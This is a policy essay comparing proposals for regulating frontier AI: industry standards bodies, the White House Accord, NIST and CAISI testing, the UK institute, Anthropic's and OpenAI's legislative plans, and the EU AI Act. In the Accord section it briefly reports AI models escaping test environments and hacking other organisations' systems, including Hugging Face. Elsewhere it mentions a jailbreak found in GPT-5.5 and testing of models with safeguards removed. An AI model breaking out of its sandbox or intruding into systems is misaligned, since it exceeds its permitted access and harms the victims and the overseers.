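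Google's paper of June 2026 proposed a body closer to a regulator, called a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a company could qualify by having used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, though Google considers this a poor measure of risk. A test based on what the model can do, such as help with a serious cyberattack, would soon replace this threshold.

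A developer would publish its own safety framework, with risk levels and the safeguards for each. Once a year, an auditor under contract to the developer would use a predefined set of documents to check whether it had followed the framework. The developer could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had kept to its framework. The public could read the framework but not the auditor's findings. Google wants the reports kept confidential because they may contain security weaknesses and trade secrets. Those are good reasons to remove some pages, but they don't explain why the overall verdict should be secret.

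It is also unclear how binding the scheme would be. The precedents in Google's paper are private bodies that write binding rules for their members under a government agency's "ultimate veto". But Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026).

Three weeks later Hassabis published a plan of his own. He wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, was "probably only a few short years away". He proposed a US-led body that would test frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. The body would be based on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees American brokers under SEC supervision.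 Independent technical experts would sit on the board, and government agencies and national laboratories would help write the tests. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

The government was working on a similar plan. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Bloomberg reported the plan three days after Hassabis's post. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan for a watchdog that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Officials hoped to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies that wanted clearer rules. Both industries would have had a larger role in setting the standards.

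By September the companies were continuing without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal. Later that month, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that the three hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies therefore seem to have dropped federal oversight because officials could not agree on it, not because they thought they were better off alone.

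| | Google's FARO (June 2026) | Hassabis's standards body (July) | Treasury plan (July) | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who would pay** | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided | Not announced |
| **Who would sit on the board** | Independent directors and industry representatives | Independent technical experts | Not announced | Not announced |
| **Government's part** | A federal agency supervises and can veto | Federal oversight | Reports to the SEC | None |
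| **Main work** | Set standards, receive annual audits | Test models before release | Vet models; kinds of test undecided | Set standards for testing and incident reports, certify auditors |
| **Power over a company** | Enforce its standards, though Walker calls the audits voluntary | Coordinate a slowdown | Undecided | Not set out |

The lack of a government role matters most for enforcement. FINRA draws its authority from the SEC, and a purely private body would lack that backing. It could expel a member or refuse to certify an auditor, but an expelled developer could keep selling its models unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required membership.

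### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, days after news of the Standards Authority came out, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This agreement with the White House created no new body. Later accounts list xAI under its parent, SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

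The accord is two pages long and asks each developer for four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
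4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The wording on hacking was a response to incidents that AI companies had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had reported similar incidents.

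The second layer addresses a failure that The New York Times described on the day of the signing. According to Duball's summary, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before one of those models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's employees saw the danger early, which supports the companies' claim to know their systems best, but the case also shows that someone with authority has to act on such warnings.

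The accord states no method for monitoring whether the companies keep their word. An auditor who discovers a failure reports it to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government or the public. Duball found no enforcement mechanism either. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start", and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the companies under review also set the standards.

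Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord has little history behind it, but seven companies made voluntary safety promises to President Biden in July 2023, and four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the new accord in 2026. It is more specific than the 2023 promises about who inside a company should check what.

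The government soon took some action to follow it up. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The force began work that month with a 120-day time limit and told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

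After meeting with the companies, the White House published their deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

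Under these dates, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. The auditor can use that time to learn how the company works, but it cannot judge compliance until the standards are in place. The standards are also "internal", so six companies could each adopt a different minimum.

The roadmap is the only item on the list that a company has to announce, so most of the results may stay private. A company could meet every deadline without publishing the minimum standards, the auditor's contract or the auditor's findings, and outsiders would then be unable to tell whether its controls had passed.

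### A stock exchange as standard-setter

Investors might insist on more openness. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require companies to undergo an annual independent examination and report publicly on their AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

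An exchange can make such a rule a condition of listing a company's shares, so a company that ignored it could be delisted. The Frontier Model Forum lacks that leverage. The SEC also reviews the exchange's rules, which preserves some of the public supervision that the Standards Authority lost. Google's own paper cites the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq among its precedents for private regulation.

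Companies choose where to list, so a developer that disliked the rule could list on a larger exchange without it or stay private. This is already a practical question, because Anthropic has issued a prospectus for a stock-market flotation. The proposal would affect the main AI companies only if they wanted the exchange's approval or if larger exchanges copied it. Public reports to shareholders may also concentrate on risks to the share price and give less attention to serious harms to outsiders that cost investors little.

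### Rules that members already meet

Critics of all these schemes argue that members can write rules they already satisfy, and the companies' own plans contain evidence for this. Google would begin by auditing each developer against the developer's own framework, which it notes most frontier developers already have. Under the December deadlines, each company sets its own minimum standards. Even an honest audit would pass a developer that had set itself a lenient limit.

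Gadinis would reply that checking existing promises is valuable in itself. OpenAI designed its non-profit board as a check on its chief executive, but the board failed when the two came into conflict. Gadinis concludes that "what binds is a procedure that someone outside inspects". A company under audit would find it harder to skip its cyber test just before a rival's launch, even if it had written the test itself. This is a persuasive answer to the problem of broken promises, which the OpenAI staff warnings suggest is a real danger, but it doesn't address promises that were too weak to begin with.

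Proponents have a separate answer to the problem of weak promises. Google sees procedural audits as a first stage. Once a FARO had common benchmarks, auditors would test the models themselves against standards that applied to every member. Independent directors and a federal agency would have a say in those standards. A developer whose own limit was looser than the standard would have to tighten it or fail the audit.

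Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises a problem that common benchmarks would not solve: Google would have decided which harms its industry's own regulator should examine. Google reserves that regulator, the FARO, for threats to national security and public safety, and treats other harms as familiar enough for ordinary law. The FARO's standards, however strict, would therefore not cover a chatbot that responded badly to a suicidal teenager. Google does ask Congress for rules on that case, including a requirement that chatbots direct such users to help.

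Smaller developers fear rules that are too hard for them to meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and said the dispute was over who writes the guardrails. This complaint and the charge that the rules will be too easy can both be true, because a rule that describes what the largest companies already do costs them almost nothing, while a newcomer may have to hire a department to meet it. Google's membership test would exempt small firms until they had built a frontier model, and they would then join a body whose first rules their competitors had written.

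Whether the reply satisfies the critics therefore depends on when auditors move from checking procedures to judging models, and on who can overrule the members if they delay. Google gives no date for that change. Its plan would at least have left a federal agency with a veto, unlike the September plan for the Standards Authority.

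## The case for standards written with a government testing institute

A federal veto over the industry's standards would do little good if the officials holding it could not tell a good test from a bad one. Supporters of a middle course want officials to learn the difference by testing models themselves, and then to write the standards with the companies. The United States already has two bodies for this purpose, both part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The NIST AI Consortium brings companies, universities and other organisations together to develop ways of measuring AI, and CAISI tests models.

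### What each side brings

Officials know things about threats that companies don't. An intelligence agency may have learned which industrial software a hostile government is trying to break into, and a test built around that software would be more useful than one built from published examples. The agency could not give this information to an industry association, but it can help design a test that government staff run in a secure laboratory. CAISSI's agreements with developers support testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, whose title uses the centre's earlier name. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

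Companies contribute the models, and NIST reports that developers frequently give the centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards. An ordinary version might refuse to write an attack program, so a tester would not learn what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. A developer would be reckless to give the unguarded version to a competitor, and might hesitate to give it to an industry body that its competitors help to run. A government institute is a safer recipient because it has no model to sell. It can also run the same test on several companies' unreleased models and compare the results, which no single developer can do.

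The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5. This is good evidence that standards should be written with a government testing institute, because the UK institute's testers had the time and the motive to look for one.

Supporters also point out that an agreement can start as soon as both sides sign it, whereas a law may take years. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, although no federal law required the companies to take part. Legislators can later draw on what the testers learned, which should reduce the risk of writing a bad test into law.

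The main weakness is that a company can refuse to take part, or withdraw after a result it dislikes. The government has other ways to apply pressure, as it did in June 2026 over models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that remembers those events may well prefer to cooperate, but then its agreement is less voluntary than it looks. An official could also use the same pressure for purposes unrelated to safety.

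### How the NIST AI Consortium works

NIST announced the group in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and the consortium began work in January 2024. Organisations apply by letter, stating the role they want, their expertise and any products or data they would use. NIST screens applicants and selects from complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis.

Each new member then normally signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation work on the same project. The laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner, so members cover their own costs. NIST expects them to contribute technical expertise in at least one listed area, such as testing methods or security vulnerabilities. It also asks for models, data or products, support for the consortium's infrastructure,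 and space for workshops. An organisation can qualify with expertise alone, so research groups without a model or product can join.

NIST says the consortium has more than 280 member organisations, but that figure is for the period before its relaunch in May 2026. The NIST member list of 20 October 2026 has about 190 names. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement after the relaunch, so some may have left and others may not have finished the paperwork.

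The list includes most of the large American AI developers and their association, the Frontier Model Forum. Other members include banks, arms manufacturers, law firms, dozens of universities, and groups that specialise in testing models, such as METR and Apollo Research. A few members, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance and the World Privacy Forum, represent people whom AI systems may harm, but there are no trade unions on the list. Individuals cannot join on their own, and a member organisation must name every employee who takes part.

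Members also accept limits on what they can tell the public. The amended agreement gives them a fixed paragraph for describing their participation, and NIST warns that it will act if it learns of statements that go further. Members may repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send draft opinion articles to NIST for clearance. On a plain reading, a member that thought the consortium was neglecting a serious risk could not tell a newspaper so without permission. Such rules may help competitors talk frankly in meetings, but they also make the consortium harder to hold to account.

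Six task groups do the work, according to NIST:

- **Testing and evaluation** prepares early drafts of standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
- **Annotation for risks and validity** builds tools for assessing a system's risks and effects.
- **Evaluation and measurement methods** looks for gaps and unanswered questions in the science of testing.
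- **Bias effects and limitations** works with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. Its goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.
- **Documentation cards** writes templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security** shares methods for measuring what models can do in those fields.

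### How a draft becomes a standard

None of these groups can issue a standard that companies must follow. NIST calls its early texts "zero drafts" because they come before the formal process begins. A draft on testing would pass through these stages:

1. NIST chooses the topic after asking for suggestions, and publishes an outline.
2. It collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it through further rounds of comment.
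3. It submits the draft to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
4. If that committee proposes the draft as a project, the AI subcommittee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, decides whether to take it up. Delegations from member countries then revise the text until they reach consensus.

The consortium is only one source of ideas for the early stages. Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, also lists emails, listening sessions run by outside groups and a standards working group. A tenants' group that never joined the consortium can therefore comment on a draft, and its comment becomes part of the public record. But NIST then submits its draft to committees where large companies have the advantage. According to NIST's *Outline* (2025) for the proposed testing standard, the agency will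 have no more influence at that stage than a typical contributor.

The process is also slow, though speed is supposed to be one advantage of working without a law. NIST asked for comments on the testing outline by September 2025, but by the end of July 2026 it still hadn't published a full draft. It had just published a full draft of the companion text on public documentation, with comments due by 16 September, according to NIST.

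Even a finished testing standard would leave the hardest decisions to developers. NIST plans a general framework to help organisations choose their own tests, because it considers the field too unsettled for detailed instructions. That judgement about the science is probably sensible, but it means a company could follow the whole standard and still set its own limits, much as under the European code.

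### What changed when "safety" left the name

On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traced the change to a recommendation in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. The new name came with practical changes.

The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), listed 17 areas in which members could offer expertise. The current list has 11. NIST removed AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), collaboration between people and AI, and "socio-technical" methods, which study how a system behaves among the people who use it. It added security vulnerabilities. An expert on fairness could still apply under another heading, such as governance or testing.

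NIST also gave the consortium new goals, including "promoting the use of U.S.-developed AI technology and systems". This weakens the argument that the state has nothing to sell. NIST doesn't own a model, but an agency that has to promote American models has some reason to avoid publishing a test that makes them look bad.

Some of the safety work remained. NIST restarted the earlier consortium's group on chemical and biological security. The group on bias and limitations could also discuss misinformation and leaks of personal data, though its stated purpose is intelligence analysis.

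The founding notice promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The current invitation to members repeats much of that sentence but omits those words, and it offers the full list of activities only to members. The earlier promise had achieved little. FedScoop found in May that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since the consortium began.

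### CAISSI's agreements with developers

CAISSI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial models. It had its present name by October 2026.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before release, assess them afterwards and carry out joint research. The government also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

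NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides how to respond to a worrying result. The announcement does not specify what the centre may publish or any result that would stop a release. These agreements therefore provide information to the government and the developer, and produce a standard only indirectly. If the centre ran the same test on every model and published the method, the test could become a standard in practice, but that depends on what officials choose to release.

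### The June order and a framework nobody else can read

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the main decisions about the most capable models to other agencies. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

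The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

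NIST has a minor part in this. The three lead agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, but the order doesn't mention the testing centre or list NIST among those the NSA's director should consult about the threshold. The measurement covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside it.

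The administration met its 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed this but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it. White House staff went through it with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with participating companies.

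Some of the framework's contents leaked. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that it was to exempt lower-cost open models. An exemption would spare small developers some work, but they can't tell whether they qualify until they know where the limit is. The White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview.

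In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without seeing it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) names Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology as the group's leaders. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and the White House does not appear to have released it by early December.

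Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its cyber test, a hostile government could learn which attacks the agency worries about, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But publishing the rules on confidentiality, deadlines and the choice of partners would give an attacker little help, and it would let a new developer prepare for a review before officials asked for one.

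Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can check the result. It proposes that research centres with long-term government contracts, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, act as assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The research centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on the developers for money. But they depend on the government, so they would be better placed to catch a technical error than to resist political pressure.

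| | NIST AI Consortium | CAISSI's agreements | June order and August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main work** | Measurement methods and early drafts of standards | Tests before and after release | Early government access to models with advanced cyber abilities |
| **Who takes part** | About 190 listed organisations | Developers that sign an agreement | Developers that volunteer |
| **Who decides** | Private and international committees decide the final text of a standard | The developer decides how to respond to a finding | The NSA's director sets the threshold; the developer decides on release |
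| **What the public can read** | Drafts for comment, but no records of meetings | NIST's summary of the agreements and some guidance | The order, but not the framework |

### How independent CAISSI is

The testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Each surviving team in the Korean science ministry's model contest was due to receive chips for half a year, which the ministry estimated to be worth about three times the centre's annual budget. A small budget makes the centre more dependent on the companies because it has less money to hire specialists, whom the companies also want, or to rent chips for long tests.

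The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who already ran NIST, would be acting director. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something. The centre has also issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing, so the Associated Press's November statement that it had stopped publishing its research was too broad or is now out of date. Such guidance is useful to other testers, but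 it doesn't tell the public how a particular company's model performed, which is closer to what Congress wanted to know.

The centre's place in the government has become unclear too. Formally, it reports directly to NIST's director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. But two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account from The Information, which said that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same account, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

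A White House official said the centre was moved because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and its leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. Others argue that being near the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because a testing unit with a small budget and an acting head is easy to ignore, and a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it stays in a Commerce Department office. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

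Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Neither news report describes this happening. If Gadinis is right about the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could already control the centre through the Commerce Department, so the move barely changes the centre's legal position. It could still change how staff behave, because a scientist may find it harder to press an unwelcome result on a supervisor whose job is to carry out the president's AI policy.

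The extra money had not visibly arrived by November, when the budget was still $10 million. Prominence also protects a tester only while the president wants to hear the results. Requiring the tester to publish its findings on a fixed schedule, with security details removed, would protect it for longer, because Congress and outside experts could see when a report was late or missing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is also part of the executive branch, similarly crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

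### The British institute and its neighbour

The UK AI Security Institute has far more money than CAISSI but no greater legal power over developers. The institute's budget is about $80 million a year, judging by the American figures. Companies give it access to their models by agreement. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister is responsible for it. The government also dropped the word "safety" from its name in February 2025.

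The larger difference is in what the institute publishes. It has released findings about named models, including the flaw in GPT-5.5, and in December 2025 it published a report on trends across about two years of its testing. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so a university can repeat some kinds of test. An institute inside a ministry is not independent of the government, and British ministers have their own reasons to keep AI companies happy. But the British case suggests that a state tester can be fairly open without formal independence if it has enough money and its ministers let it publish.

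Neither institute can examine every product built on a general-purpose model, so private auditors will do much of the checking. The British government planned a separate group for them, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, in a roadmap it published in September 2025. "Assurance" here includes auditing, testing and certification. The consortium's first tasks were a voluntary code of ethics for people who do this work, a description of the skills they need, and guidance on the information developers should give them.

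This consortium sets standards for the people who check AI and leaves the requirements for models to others. Its work could be useful in the United States, where companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire auditors before they have settled their minimum standards. The guidance on information may be more valuable than the code of ethics, because even an honest and skilled auditor cannot find a fault in a model the developer will not let them test. Developers can still refuse to allow testing as long as the guidance is voluntary.

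## The case for standards set by law and enforced by a regulator

A law can bind developers whether or not they agree to it. Meta refused to sign the European code of practice, but it still has to comply with the AI Act. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House Accord, so it does not apply to them. Voluntary schemes also tend to miss the firms that most need checking, because companies that want to save money on testing have the most reason to stay out, which leaves careful companies paying for tests that careless competitors skip.

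Supporters of legislation also argue that legislators should decide how much risk is acceptable, because voters can at least remove those who set the limit badly. A good test might show how much a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, but it cannot determine whether that much help is acceptable. That depends on how people weigh the model's benefits against the harm, and the patients who would suffer in an attack have no share in the developer's revenue. Scientists at a state testing institute may measure the danger well, but they are not elected and have no special authority to accept that danger on other people's behalf.

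Legal standards keep their democratic advantage even if legislators leave the testing to specialists, as long as legislators set the safety limit themselves or decide who must set it and by what public procedure. A statute that lets each developer choose its own limit loses much of that advantage, however large the fines.

### Amodei's agency with the power to block a model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to favour little more than disclosure rules. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that legislators in 2023 and 2024 would have been guessing which dangers would appear and how to test for them. He changed his mind because of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. He now wants an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of a frontier model. That power would cover only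 four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

Anthropic (2026) published a detailed proposal alongside the essay. The proposal would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for the four risks, publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, and tell the agency about critical incidents within 15 days.

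Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

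The detailed proposal is more tentative about blocking models than the essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei as wanting a federal agency that could block a release immediately, "from Day 1". Anthropic's paper offers lawmakers a range of options and suggests that they could begin with a lighter approach. Under one option, the agency could act only in these cases:

- The developer had not completed or published the required documents.
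- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that the model, with its safeguards in place, posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, and it might have to ask a court for each remedy. These limits would protect a developer from a hostile official, but they would also prevent the agency's scientists from acting on a danger that a competent evaluator had missed.

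The paper does not specify how much risk counts as "significant", so in practice the private firm evaluating a model would often decide. Its judgement could then determine when officials were allowed to use the power Congress would give them to block a model. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the limit themselves or by requiring the agency to set it through public rule-making.

Anthropic would have to obey the law it proposes, so it has an interest in the wording. Axios reports that critics fear certification would entrench the largest developers. The revenue and spending thresholds partly address this concern by exempting startups. Anthropic also proposes that compliance should not protect a developer from lawsuits, which is hard to explain as self-interest.

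### Altman's international forum

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants common rules across countries. He wrote in the Financial Times in July 2026 that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). In the same article, he proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would agree on standards, assess what models can do, and then make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

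Access is therefore the forum's main means of enforcement. A country without a frontier developer would have a strong reason to join, but China, which has capable developers, would lose much less by staying out. The threat of losing access would also do little to restrain an American developer, which would still have its own model. The United States would still need a domestic law requiring OpenAI and its competitors to follow the forum's standards.

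One of Altman's models for a regulator is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, whereas developers train AI models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. AI inspectors would need access to computing records and the models themselves, and governments would have to compel companies to provide it.

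The appeal to elected representatives also has a weakness, because a US-led forum might answer to American voters, but people in a country that joined mainly to get access would have much less influence over its rules. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges G7 leaders to accept the companies' offer of common standards only if governments and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable.

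OpenAI's plans for domestic oversight are weaker than Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. It also finds that most of what the scheme depends on does not exist yet, including threshold definitions and organisations able to do the assessments.

### From a European duty to a fine

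The EU has already passed its law. For a developer, the system works as follows:

1. The developer works out which rules apply. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk.
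2. Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and carry out the duties on evaluation, incidents and security.
3. The provider shows that it complies, usually by following the code of practice. One that hasn't signed can expect more requests for information.
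4. The AI Office begins with "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its first tool of choice. If talking is not enough, officials can demand documents. They can then demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.
5. The Office can order the provider to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers a suitable remedy first, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.
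6. The Commission can impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself. This avoids the uneven enforcement that has weakened European privacy law, where each country has its own regulator.

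Providers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The legislators required them to assess and reduce systemic risks but did not set an acceptable level of risk, and the code left each signatory to write its own acceptance criteria. The democratic argument for legislation therefore supports the Act's duties much more strongly than it supports the limits that companies apply under them. Still, a European official can challenge a lenient limit and order changes, which nobody in government could do under the companies' planned Standards Authority.

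### Who drafted the code, and who got into the room

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting in four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and the medical AI researcher Matthias Samwald. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations registered to take part. Work began in September 2024, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

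Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that the process favoured the model providers. The Commission had invited providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on large plenary meetings and written comments. The Commission explained that providers were the ones who would have to apply the code.

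That is a good reason to ask companies whether a procedure would work, but not a reason to give a hospital association or a civil-rights group less time with the drafters, since these groups know more about what happens when a model is used badly. One change in the text gives the complaint some support. An early draft included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to examine, and a later draft moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. This does not prove that lobbying worked, because the chairs may have had their own reasons for the change. Meta's refusal to sign is evidence that the companies did not get everything they wanted.

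### Private standards that become part of the law

The code is meant to serve until a harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models. The Commission requests such a standard from the European standards bodies, private organisations whose committees consist largely of industry experts. The committees draft the text, and the Commission checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the law, so in a dispute officials would have to show that it had not.

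The arrangement gives private drafters a great deal of influence over what a law requires, but two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have restored some public control.

The first case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction had built on crushed stone from a supplier called Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder blamed pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private body had written.

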